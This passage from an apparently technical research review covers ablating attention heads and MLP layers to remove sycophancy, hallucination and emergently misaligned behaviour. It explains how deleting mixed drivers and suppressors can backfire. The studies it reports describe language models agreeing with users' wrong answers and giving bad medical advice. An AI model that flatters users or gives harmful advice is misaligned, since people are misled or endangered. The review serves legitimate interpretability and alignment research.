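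The interventions also differ. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* replaced a head's output with output from unrelated text, which usually makes the final vector smaller. The newer study gave the core the opposite signal, which can make the vector larger, and did in Gemma and Qwen at high doses on true statements. The 4.5 per cent limit comes from three units, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 50 pairs of statements per model. The researchers say this limit doesn't apply to deletions. Anyone deleting components should therefore still expect rescaling to affect the score.

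### Why zero, mean and resample ablation disagree

The dose axis also helps to explain why different ablations of the same component can give different results. Replacing the core neuron's activation with a value v is equivalent to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

For example, let the activation be 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner, so that m = 1. On the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of 2 × (0 − 1)/6 = −⅓, which slightly inverts the signal. Suppose also that a counterweight contributes −0.1 − 0.6λ. Its contribution on the true statement then depends on the replacement:

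| Replacement for the core's activation | Dose | Counterweight's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over both statements | 0 | −0.1 |
| Zero | −⅓ | +0.1 |
| Value from a similar true statement | +1 | −0.7 |
| Value from the false partner | −1 | +0.5 |

The counterweight opposes the verdict after mean ablation but supports it after zero ablation. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +⅓ and the contribution is −0.3. The average over the pair is −0.1, the same as for mean ablation, so the two methods agree on a test set with equal numbers of true and false statements. They still disagree on a set with only one kind, which an engineer could easily end up with by testing only prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

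Doses from mean ablation aren't uniform either. The formula divides by a − a′, so a pair with nearly equal activations can receive a very large dose. In the true/false task, doses from mean ablation reached 5.1 in magnitude. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation took L9H6 outside the natural range on 40 per cent of prompt pairs, but L9H9 on only 8 per cent. If resample ablation draws from a balanced set of true and false statements, the dose is roughly +1 or −1 with about equal probability.

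Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is the same on every prompt, while zero ablation removes that part too. A small experiment on Gemma-2-2B in May 2026 compared the two methods using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's internal vectors into features that each respond to a few kinds of input. For a feature that responded to repeated words and phrases, zeroing head 3 in layer 12 reduced the feature's activity by 57 per cent, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised it by 7 per cent. For another feature and another head, both methods reduced activity by about 30 per cent. The two methods could disagree on the first feature if the constant part of the head's output supports the feature while the varying part slightly suppresses it. But the experiment didn't test that explanation, and zeroing may instead have put the model into an unusual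 state. The experiment covered one layer of one model and measured internal features, not a behaviour.

In 2024, Li and Janson proposed a less arbitrary method called optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the model the lowest average loss on the task. No constant could avoid the remaining increase in loss, so that increase is a better measure of how much the task depends on the component.

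That goal differs from removing a behaviour. If the loss rewards the model for reproducing the behaviour, optimal ablation picks the constant that best preserves it. An engineer could instead choose the constant that minimises the behaviour score, but would also have to limit the damage to the model's other abilities. That constant would still change the component's output by a different amount on each prompt, so it could weaken the behaviour on average while strengthening it on some prompts.

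## Tests on hallucination, sycophancy and other whole behaviours

The experiments on GPT-2 small and the dose experiments measured a margin between tokens. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour usually cares about its rate, meaning the share of answers that show it, and the margin and the rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose the margin, measured as a logit difference, is −0.5 on six prompts where the model resists the user and +3 on four prompts where it gives in. The average margin is 0.9 and the rate is 40 per cent. If an ablation moves all ten prompts to +0.5, the average margin falls to 0.5 but the rate rises to 100 per cent.

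A model that already shows a behaviour 100 per cent of the time can't show it more often, and a badly damaged model may stop showing it because it no longer answers sensibly. Tests on whole behaviours therefore need a separate measure of general ability, as well as a control in which researchers delete random heads.

### Hallucination in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images. If a question wrongly assumes that a picture contains a dog, the model may describe one anyway. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of error in five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

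They paired each misleading question with a neutral one about the same image. Their score was the log-probability of the answer that follows the false premise minus that of the answer that fits the image. They ran the model on the misleading question, replaced one head's output with its output on the neutral question, and averaged the change in score over 256 examples. They called a head hallucination-driving if the replacement lowered the score (a driver under resample ablation) and hallucination-resisting if it raised the score (a suppressor).

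The drivers had more total weight than the suppressors in every model, by a factor of 1.51 on average. But the suppressors' weight was concentrated in fewer heads. On average, the top five suppressors held 27.2 per cent of their group's total, while the top five drivers held 14.0 per cent of theirs. By a rough estimate, which combines averages over different models, the top five suppressors had 1.3 times the weight of the top five drivers. This suggests that ranking heads by absolute effect would put several suppressors near the top.

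Jiang and colleagues then zeroed heads throughout the generation of an answer and counted how often the model followed the false premise on 500 held-out cases. They compared five conditions:

- With no ablation, the model had its ordinary hallucination rate.
- Deleting random heads left the rate close to that level, averaged over five random draws.
- Deleting only drivers lowered the rate in all five models.
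- Deleting only suppressors raised it in all five.
- Deleting the top 30 drivers and the top 30 suppressors together gave a rate between those from deleting either group alone.

Adding suppressors to the deleted set cancelled some or all of the benefit of deleting drivers, which is a direct measurement of suppressor contamination. Jiang and colleagues write that the joint rate "often approaches or exceeds" the unedited rate, so the joint ablation backfired in at least one model. In their discussion, they don't name the models or test whether the excess was larger than chance would produce. With 500 cases and a rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so a small excess would be weak evidence of backfiring.

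The two Qwen models allow the cleanest comparison because their full driving set also had 30 heads. The only difference between their joint and driver-only ablations was that the joint one removed the 30 suppressors too. Removing these heads still raised the rate after the drivers were gone, so as a group they were still suppressors. In GPT-2 small, however, L10H7 became a driver once the Name Mover Heads were gone. The difference may arise because driving influence in the vision-language models is spread over many heads, so much of it remains for the suppressors to oppose after 30 are deleted.

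In the other three models, the full driving set had 47 to 64 heads, so the joint ablation probably deleted fewer drivers than the driver-only ablation, which may explain some of the gap between the two rates. The random control was also limited because it matched the number of heads in the driving set, which for the Qwen models was half the number in the joint ablation.

The backfire can happen without any interaction between heads. Drivers have more total weight, but the top 30 suppressors probably account for a larger share of their group's weight than the top 30 drivers do of theirs. The two deleted sets could therefore have nearly equal weight, in which case adding up the separate effects of deleting each head would put the rate near or above its starting point.

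The evidence that drivers alone are safe to delete is stronger. The table gives hallucination rates on the benchmark's test questions about objects.

| Model | Drivers zeroed | Unedited rate (%) | Rate after zeroing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| InternVL3 | 47 | 69.0 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 50 | 44.4 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA | 64 | 86.4 | 66.1 |

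Jiang and colleagues selected the heads using only questions about objects. Zeroing the same heads also lowered the rate on questions with false premises about attributes and relations, and on a second benchmark. Across all 20 combinations of model and test, the reduction ranged from 3 to 32 points.

Zeroing the drivers can lower the rate without making more answers correct, because the rate counts only whether an answer follows the false premise. To limit the loss of accuracy on neutral questions, Jiang and colleagues built a version that zeroes the drivers only when a simple classifier detects a conflict between question and image. The classifier uses the suppressors' outputs, so those heads must stay intact. Accuracy on neutral questions still fell, by less than 2 points in three models, 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA.

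### Zeroing "sycophancy heads" can increase sycophancy

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports the largest backfire. In its prompts, a user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?". A model counts as sycophantic if it agrees with a wrong answer.

Pandey ranked heads by the length of the difference between each head's average output when the user is wrong and its average output when the user is right. A length has no sign, so it can't show whether the head pushes the model towards agreement or away from it. Pandey made a second ranking from true and false statements with no user opinion, then kept the heads near the top of both. Gemma-2-2B had 13 such heads out of 208.

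Zeroing all 13 raised Gemma's sycophancy rate from 28 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. Pandey gives no sample size or interval for these figures, and Gemma's unedited rate reached 52 per cent in another experiment. But if the test used 100 prompts, as a related experiment did, noise would be unlikely to explain even a rise from 52 to 81 per cent.

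Pandey also zeroed the shared heads in five other models. The table gives the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing. One control used random heads that matched the shared heads in number and in the size of their output matrices, and the other matched only the number.

| Model | Heads zeroed | Shared heads | Size-matched heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 | +0.22 |
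| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 | +0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

Deleting the shared heads moved five of the six models towards agreement. The evidence is strong for Gemma, Mixtral and Llama, where the controls produced much smaller changes. It is weak for Mistral, where deleting heads of matching size had two thirds of the effect.

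In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the sycophancy rate fell by 61 points from 100 per cent. The rate could not have risen, but the logit difference could have, and it fell too. The same selection rule therefore found heads whose removal increased sycophancy in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen. Pandey also reports that Qwen's accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing if half the statements are true. Unlike Gemma's result, this one can't rule out general damage.

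### Why the selection found suppressors

Pandey's choice of contrast helps to explain the backfire. Pandey compared prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right, and these differ mainly in whether the stated answer is true. A head that responds to this difference may be detecting the user's error, and deleting that head would remove a reason to disagree. Pandey interprets the heads as carrying a signal that a statement is wrong. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* that the heads probably reflect truthfulness, not the user's opinion.

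Removing a single direction can also increase the behaviour it was meant to reduce. Pandey took the average difference in the residual stream between the two kinds of prompt, called it the sycophancy direction and projected it out. Sycophancy rose from 10.5 to 100 per cent in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B.

This explanation doesn't establish that each of Gemma's 13 heads was originally a suppressor. Pandey reports the effect of zeroing them together, so some could have been weak drivers whose effects reversed once the others were zeroed.

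Mistral's shared heads may show such an inversion, favouring agreement when all other heads are ablated and opposing it in the intact model. With every attention head ablated, the logit difference was −1.43, and restoring the top shared heads raised it to −0.87. In the intact model, zeroing the shared heads raised the score by 0.45. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two tests may not have used exactly the same heads or prompts, and the size-matched control accounts for much of the 0.45.

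MLP layers in the same part of a model can also have opposite effects. Pandey ablated 16 MLP layers of Qwen2.5-72B one at a time on 100 prompts. Eight were in the region that contains the shared heads. Ablating layer 70 lowered the agreement score by 1.72, but ablating layers 62, 74 and 78 raised it by 4.03, 2.22 and 4.70. These four changes remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The changes from all eight layers add up to about +9.6, so ablating all the region's MLP layers together would greatly increase agreement if the effects were additive. Pandey did not test this.

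### Nulls in the largest models

Replacing 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their average outputs changed the sycophancy rate by +3.5 points, with an interval from −10 to +17. This null result is compatible with a moderate reduction, no effect or a substantial increase. Comparing it with the 61-point fall in Qwen3-8B can't show that larger models respond differently, because Pandey zeroed heads in Qwen and mean-ablated them in Llama.

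Pandey attributes the null result to redundancy, since the 57 heads are only about 1 per cent of the model's heads. But Llama-3.3-70B has the same architecture, and zeroing 51 of its heads, an equally small share, raised its logit difference by 4.60. Ablating so few heads can therefore have an effect, at least when the ablation is more drastic.

Mean-ablating the shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B raised the sycophancy rate by 3 percentage points, from 3.5 per cent. Pandey attributes the small change to the low starting rate. That would explain why the test couldn't detect a large fall, but not why there was no large rise, since projecting out the sycophancy direction raised the same model's rate by 27 points.

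### Removing heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen and colleagues used a different contrast and got the intended reduction in sycophancy. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice science questions, each with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly without the sentence and incorrectly with it.

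To separate heads that carry the opinion from heads that select any answer, Chen and colleagues added a version of the question with no opinion and two answer labels swapped. The model's answer also changes letter in this version, but legitimately, because the labels moved. They then patched each head's output from the original question into the version with the opinion and the version with swapped labels. In Llama, late heads affected both versions. A small group of heads at or before layer 16, which they called opinion heads, mainly affected the version with the opinion.

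Patching the four strongest opinion heads in Llama cut the sycophancy rate from 100 to 13.5 per cent, and patching more changed little. The researchers also zeroed each opinion head on its own and ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy with and without the user's opinion. The best single ablation raised accuracy by 44 points when the opinion was included, and none lowered accuracy on the original questions by more than 6 points. Zeroing more and more of the heads together, in ranked order, removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. In their main discussion, the researchers don't mention any point at which zeroing another head made the results worse.

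This is good evidence that deleting several heads together can reduce sycophancy. Unlike Pandey's ranking by length, ranking heads by their measured effect on the behaviour separates those that increase it from those that reduce it. The ranking also places heads lower if the model needs them for other purposes, which patching alone would not reveal.

But the test could not have detected an increase in sycophancy. It used only questions on which a stated wrong opinion changed the unedited model's answer, so the sycophancy rate started at 100 per cent and could not rise. In Llama, a stated wrong opinion could change the model's answer on about a third of the questions it otherwise reliably got right. An ablation could have made the model sycophantic on some of the other two thirds, and this test would have missed it. A fair estimate of the net effect also needs questions on which the unedited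 model kept its answer.

### The same heads under a different kind of pressure

Chen and colleagues found largely the same opinion heads when they used free-form trivia questions, stated the opinion in a second turn or described the answer without naming it. In each case, eight of the top ten heads in Llama matched the original list. When the user merely expressed doubt by asking "Are you sure?", only four of the ten matched, and the correlation between heads' effects in the two settings fell to 0.27.

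Some heads had opposite effects in the two settings. They made the wrong answer less likely when the user stated an opinion, but made the model more likely to abandon the right answer when the user expressed doubt. Several of them encoded the model's original answer after the user expressed doubt, which suggests that they suppress it. Deleting these heads to stop the model from giving in to doubt could therefore make it more likely to accept false statements from the user. The effects were measured by patching one head at a time, so the result of deleting the heads is still a prediction.

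In Pandey's experiments, zeroing 29 heads in Llama-3.3-70B lowered the agreement rate by 6.5 points (interval 3.8 to 9.5) on 200 prompts about contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All 29 are among the 51 heads whose removal made the model agree more on factual questions. The groups differ in size, so individual heads may not have opposite effects on the two kinds of question. But someone who tested only opinions could conclude that such heads were safe to delete, and by deleting them make the model more likely to confirm factual errors.

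### Reading the KL results for pairs of heads

The KL scores in *Gotta Catch them all*, discussed earlier, can't show whether an ablation made the model more or less sycophantic, but the results for pairs of heads give some indirect evidence of opposition.

The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to play an agreeable character and then zeroed two heads in layer 22, L22H10 and L22H11. The heads' separate KL scores added up to 0.019, but their joint score was 0.004. At least one head must have scored 0.0095 or more by itself, so zeroing that head alone changed the output more than twice as much as zeroing both. Zeroing the other head as well must have undone part of that change.

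Opposing effects on the output explain this pattern better than the researchers' view that these heads are redundant and act as backups for each other. Backups should give the opposite pattern, as in the OR gate described earlier. One head also can't be acting through the other, because they are in the same layer. However, we can't tell from the KL scores which head, if either, favours sycophancy.

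Two other pairs had joint scores below 30 per cent of the sum, which also implies some cancellation. Three pairs had joint scores between 1.4 and 1.7 times the sum, which the researchers interpret as cooperation. But two equal heads that push in the same direction can score twice the sum without interacting, so these ratios don't demonstrate cooperation.

These scores also cover a small part of the model's computation. The top ten heads together produced at most 4.4 per cent of the change that came from zeroing a full layer.

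### A population of small transformers

All these studies examined models that someone else had trained, usually one copy of each. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers themselves to classify strings of brackets. The models had one to three layers, with two or four heads in each layer.

Two rules fitted every training example. One was to accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other was to accept such a string only if the brackets were also properly nested. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested.

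Some heads attended differently to positions where closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones so far, which is the information the nesting rule requires. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule, so removing them strengthened the nesting behaviour. An engineer who chose which heads to delete by their attention patterns could therefore increase the behaviour they wanted to remove.

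The same problem arises with L10H7, which attends to the same name as the heads it opposes. The population of models adds evidence that this isn't a quirk of one training run. In a second experiment, with 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model followed, but ablating the heads didn't change behaviour on new sentences. Across the two experiments, heads whose attention matched a behaviour could suppress it or have no measurable effect on it.

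Li and colleagues also found that the effects of ablation on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effects on unfamiliar ones, so heads that seem safe to delete on the test prompts may not be safe to delete on others. Some one-layer models judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket, a crude rule they didn't rely on for familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that this rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If they are right, a model can suppress a behaviour on every test prompt and still show it on other prompts.

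### How often backfire has been shown

The table compares the joint ablations in large models by how the researchers chose the heads.

| Study and models | Selection of heads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, five vision-language models | Drivers only, by signed effect | Rate fell in all five |
| Jiang and colleagues, same models | 30 drivers and 30 suppressors | Rate often close to or above the unedited one |
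| Chen and colleagues, three language models | Opinion heads, by measured benefit | Sycophancy fell, from a starting rate of 100 per cent |
| Pandey, six language models | Shared heads, by unsigned size | Agreement score rose in five and fell in one |

Backfire occurs in whole behaviours as well as in token margins on template tasks. Gemma-2-2B is the clearest case, because the rise was large, factual accuracy held steady and the control heads had much less effect on the logit difference. The agreement score also rose sharply compared with controls in Mixtral and Llama-3.3-70B, though a change in score doesn't measure how many answers changed.

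These results can't be used to estimate how often backfire happens. All five increases in Pandey's experiments come from one selection rule, which probably picked heads that detect errors. Jiang and colleagues included suppressors on purpose. All the models are open, and several belong to the same families.

How the heads were chosen predicts the outcome better than the type of behaviour or the size of the model does. When researchers chose heads by their signed effect, deleting them together reduced the behaviour in all eight models, although three of those tests could not have shown an increase. When they ignored the sign or deliberately included suppressors, the behaviour often persisted or increased, which fits suppressor contamination. None of these experiments shows a set of heads that each reduced a whole behaviour when deleted alone but increased it when deleted together. Zeroing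 Gemma's 13 heads one at a time would take little extra work and could reveal such a case, since the joint result is already known.

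## When the ablation is written into the weights

The experiments on sycophancy and hallucination changed the models' computations at run time but not their weights. An engineer releasing a corrected model would usually edit the weights, and that edit affects every prompt and every token position, including the user's question and each token of the answer. A head that drives the behaviour on the test prompts may suppress it on others, as L10H7 does, but the edit removes the head for all of them.

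In other respects, an experiment at run time can reproduce the edit exactly. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that editing one component's output matrix has the same result as making the equivalent change to its output during a run, if the model recomputes all later components. In five small transformers, the two methods differed by less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates components this way, by multiplying their outputs by zero at every token position. Faster estimates often skip the recomputation, which can make them badly wrong.

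### What a frozen estimate misses

Khemais works out the error for an attention head and the MLP that follows it in the same layer. The calculation uses these symbols:

- a is the head's internal result, before its output matrix.
- W is the output matrix, so the head adds Wa to the residual stream.
- P is a projector, a matrix that picks out the part of a to remove.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.
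- r is the stream after attention in the intact model.
- g(r) is what the MLP adds when the stream is r, including the normalisation step before it.

The edit replaces W with W(I − P). The head then adds Wa − WPa to the residual stream instead of Wa, so the stream loses η = WPa. If P = I, the edit deletes the whole head.

The MLP now reads r − η and adds g(r − η). An estimate that freezes the MLP's activations still uses g(r), so it misses

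Δ = g(r − η) − g(r)

If the engineer also projects directions out of the MLP's output, using a second projector Q, the missing term becomes (I − Q)Δ. If they edit only the MLP, η is zero and the estimate is exact.

In an invented one-dimensional example, r is 4, the head contributed 2 of that, and the MLP adds −r²/5 to the stream. The behaviour score is the stream's final value.

| | Stream after attention | MLP adds | Score |
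|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| Head deleted, MLP frozen | 2 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Head deleted, MLP recomputed | 2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

The frozen estimate predicts that the behaviour will disappear, but the edit strengthens it. The missing term is 2.4.

Khemais calls Δ an interaction, but it differs from the interaction I(A,B) used so far. It can be large when only one component is edited, because it measures the head's influence through the MLP. The formula splits it into two parts:

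Δ = −g′(r)η − R, where ‖R‖ ≤ Λ‖η‖²

Here g′(r) is the slope of g at r (a matrix of slopes in a real model), and Λ is a bound on the curvature of g. In the example, the slope is −1.6, so the first part is 3.2, and R is 0.8. Halving the edit would halve the first part and cut the bound on R to a quarter. For a small edit within one layer, the slope therefore predicts whether the frozen estimate is too high or too low.

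Setting a limit on the acceptable error is harder. Khemais tested 39 combinations of components in the five transformers and compared predictions that ignore Δ with the edited networks' actual answers. The predictions matched less often as the measured error grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. But a cut-off that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed when Khemais applied it to the full set of 39.

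Limits computed from the weights don't help much either. Khemais derives a formula for Λ in a companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, but on the small transformers it gave values 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. A similar limit for attention, computed from the weights of a larger model, was typically about 170,000 times too high.

### Restoring a behaviour and removing it

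Researchers often find components by patching, which means copying a component's output from one prompt into a run on another. Khemais shows why deleting a set of components may not remove a behaviour, even if patching that set restores it.

Suppose a component contributes p to the score on prompt A and q on prompt B, and no other component responds when its output changes. Patching its output from A into B changes B's score by p − q, the difference between its contributions on the two prompts. Deleting the component changes B's score by −q, which depends only on its contribution on B.

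In Khemais's example, several components each contribute +1 on A and −0.5 on B. With only two such components, the scores are 2 on A and −1 on B. Patching either component's value from A into B raises B's score from −1 to 0.5, which reverses the model's decision. Deleting either one from B raises the score only to −0.5, so the decision doesn't change.

The two tests can also disagree about whether a component is a driver or a suppressor. Suppose it contributes −0.5 on a prompt that produces the behaviour and −2 on a neutral prompt. Resample ablation copies in the neutral value, which lowers the score by 1.5, so the component looks like a driver. Setting its weights to zero raises the score by 0.5, as removing a suppressor would. A permanent mean ablation, which fixes the contribution at the average of −1.25, would lower the score by 0.75. The test should therefore use the same replacement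 as the planned edit. But a mismatch isn't always harmful. Jiang and colleagues selected drivers by resample ablation and then zeroed them, and hallucination fell in all five vision-language models.

Khemais found a large mismatch between the effects of patching a layer and editing its weights in a small transformer trained to look up symbols. The network saw three pairs of symbols, then a marker and one more symbol, and had to give that symbol's partner. The marker showed whether the symbol was in a fixed code, which the network had to decode first. Patching a single MLP layer between coded and uncoded prompts restored the full difference in score and changed the answer 85 per cent of the time. After Khemais edited the same layer's weights, the network still answered 57 per cent of the affected prompts correctly.

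*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports a related mismatch in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Ablating head 2 had the largest effect in layer 0, while patching head 2 had the largest effect in layer 6.

### A larger edit that reversed the result

In one of the symbol-lookup networks, deleting more components reversed the effect of the first deletion. Before any edit, the network made neither of the two systematic errors in the table.

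| Edited component | Uncoded prompts | Coded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 93% wrongly decoded | 96.3% correct |
| The same head and its layer's MLP | 99.7% correct | 97.7% wrongly left undecoded |

Suppose the unwanted behaviour is reading the symbol without decoding it. Editing the head almost eliminates this on uncoded prompts. Editing the MLP as well brings the behaviour back, and on coded prompts it raises the rate from zero to 97.7 per cent.

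The MLP's response to the missing head could contribute to the reversal under the larger edit, but the sum of the removed contributions could also explain it. Those contributions totalled 6.3 logits in magnitude, averaged over the two kinds of prompt. The midpoint between the two original scores was 4.2 logits from zero, so removing that much could move both scores to the other side of zero. A separate result for editing the MLP alone would help distinguish suppressor contamination from sign inversion, but Khemais does not give one.

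The tested edits produced both errors almost completely in only one of the five networks. In each of the other four, at least one of the errors stayed below 50 per cent. Khemais then trained another small network on a different lookup task and tested 15 combinations of components on 60 pairs of prompts. Enlarging the edited set reversed a clear result eight times, but all eight came from two of the pairs.

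### A test in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

The companion paper applies the same ideas to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that nobody trained to have this structure. It uses the name-completion task with five pairs of names. For each pair, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLP layers for up to six that would transfer the answer from one prompt to another when patched, then set the outputs of all the selected components to zero and recomputed everything after them.

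| Names | Score difference restored by patching | Difference left after zeroing | Head–MLP interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 100% | 24.5% | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 96.3% | 22.4% | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | 99.9% | 16.8% | 0.066 |
| Anna and Mike | 100% | 76.1% | no MLP in the set |
| Lucy and Sam | 67.3% | 39.6% | no MLP in the set |

For the Anna and Mike prompts, patching six components transferred the answer completely, but zeroing the same six left most of the difference between the prompts intact. An engineer who relied on the patching result would have expected zeroing to work much better than it did.

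The sets also varied between names. One head, in layer 25, appeared in all five sets, and another appeared in four. The other 16 components each appeared in at most three, and most of them in only one. Even within this simple task, a list of components found with one pair of names may not work for another.

The last column gives the size of I(A,B) for one head and one MLP, divided by the sum of the sizes of their separate effects. Deleting two drivers together can increase the behaviour only if this ratio exceeds 1, and the ratios here are far below that. A weak driver's effect could still change sign. For Sarah and Tom, both components were drivers and their interaction was −0.117 logits, so deleting both removed about 7 per cent less than the sum of their effects.

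Khemais looked for a rule that would predict the interaction's sign from the two separate effects and found none. The sign of their sum was correct for two of the three pairs of components but not for Sarah and Tom. There is reason to doubt that any simple rule exists, because the interaction depends on how the first edit's change travels through the layers in between and how the second component responds to it, and the separate effects don't show either.

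Five pairs of names and three interactions are too few to estimate how often such problems occur. The head and the MLP were in different layers in all three cases, so these cases don't test the single-layer formula. Khemais also measured edits that spanned several layers in the small transformers. Errors within layers and errors between layers often partly cancelled. For one pair of heads, the median error within layers was 3.85 logits, but the median total error was only 0.11. A large error in one part of the calculation therefore doesn't mean that the final prediction will be far off.

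### Giving each component its own edit

Deleting a set of components treats them all alike, whereas *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) strengthens some and weakens others. For each attention or MLP layer, it first computes a direction v, the average difference between the layer's output in answers with the desired quality and in answers without it. It then scores each head or neuron by g, the cosine similarity between its average output and v. A score of 1 means that the component's average output points in the same direction as v, and −1 means that it points in the opposite direction.

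The strength of the edit is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α control how many components change and by how much. With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a component with g = 0.3 gets a strength of 0.5, one with g = −0.6 gets −2, and one with g = 0.1 stays the same.

The edit multiplies the part of a component's output that lies along v by

1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖

where W is the component's output matrix and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. A positive λ amplifies this part. A negative one shrinks it, removes it entirely when λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖, and reverses it beyond that point. If v points towards truthfulness, the method strengthens components that already support truthful answers, whereas an unsigned deletion might remove them.

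This reduces the risk of suppressor contamination, but only if g has the right sign. The score measures what a component writes directly and does not include how later components change in response. In GPT-2 small, for example, the direct and total effects of head L9H6 have opposite signs, so a rule based on direct writes could edit that head in the wrong direction.

After the edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferred a truthful answer to a false one on 53.1 per cent of questions, up from 40.3 per cent, but its average accuracy on three unrelated tests fell from 65.8 to 62.7 per cent. A broken model can score higher than a working one on this measure of truthfulness. A version that edited every component reached 57.95 per cent but scored zero on all the unrelated tests.

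Sun and colleagues also used the method to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Its average reasoning length fell from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens on a set of mathematics problems and from 4,324 to 3,322 on programming questions. The shorter reasoning probably reduced accuracy somewhat. Across four tests, the edited model averaged 79 per cent with about 3,470 tokens, while a variant of the edit that responded to different inputs averaged 88 per cent with about 5,350.

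The method sets each component's strength separately, using an objective that adds up their scores, so it assumes that the edits don't interact. Sun and colleagues tested complete edited models and discarded settings that produced broken text. They also compared editing only attention heads with editing only MLP neurons, and found heads mattered more for truthfulness and neurons for reasoning length. But they didn't compare the effect of a joint edit with the summed effects of the separate edits, so their results can't show how much the components interacted.

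*Keel* (2026) describes how an AI system edited a smaller vision-language model. One edit targeted a direction in each of four heads associated with endless repetition. Repetitive answers that ran until they were cut off made up 25.0 per cent of the diagnostic set before the edit, 13.3 per cent with the directions removed and 7.1 per cent with them reversed. Editing the four heads together reduced the repetition, and reversal, the stronger edit, reduced it more, although the figures come from the AI editor's own report.

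*SWEET* (2026) edits models to stop them from relying on misleading features of reasoning problems. It applies one direction to MLP neurons and another to attention heads. Applying both directions to both kinds of component gave lower average accuracy across five models. The broader edit also used a larger budget for one group of heads than the paper's other tests, so the loss could come from editing too much rather than from interactions.

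### From 1,008 units to 17 heads

An informal experiment from August 2026 is another place to look for sets that get worse as they grow. Its author took a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice and divided it into 784 heads and 224 slices of MLP layers. From these 1,008 units, the author shortlisted the 200 whose weights the training had changed most, tested each one individually, and then built up a set one unit at a time. A unit stayed in the set only if it improved the medical score without lowering the score on general science questions too much.

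The search ended with 17 heads. When the author replaced their outputs with those from the original model, 27 of 36 answers were safe, compared with 3 before the repair and 30 for the original model. The author doesn't report how many units the search rejected because they made the set worse, so we can't tell how common such units were. In a second model, a looser limit let the set grow from 5 units to 14, and safe answers rose from 5 to 7 out of 12.

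This was patching between two models, and the author has not written the patch into the weights. Copying the 17 heads' weights from the original model wouldn't reproduce the repair, because the heads would still read the retrained model's residual stream. Deleting the heads would be a different intervention from both patching and copying weights.

The author also deleted units that supported three personality traits in a chat model by setting them to zero. Removing 12 units chosen for sycophancy lowered the rate of sycophancy from 97 to 78 per cent and barely affected the other traits tested. Removing 17 units chosen jointly for sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness lowered all three, but raised answers associated with psychopathy from 9 to 35 per cent, narcissism from 20 to 36 per cent and Machiavellianism from 14 to 26 per cent.

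The author suggests that the deleted units had been helping to suppress these other traits. General damage to the model could also explain the result. Each question had two options, so more guessing would move every rate towards 50 per cent, and all six rates moved that way. Accuracy on the science questions fell by only 7 points, which makes widespread guessing less likely but doesn't rule out guessing on the personality questions. The author reported no case in either experiment where ablating a larger set left more of the targeted behaviour than ablating a smaller one.
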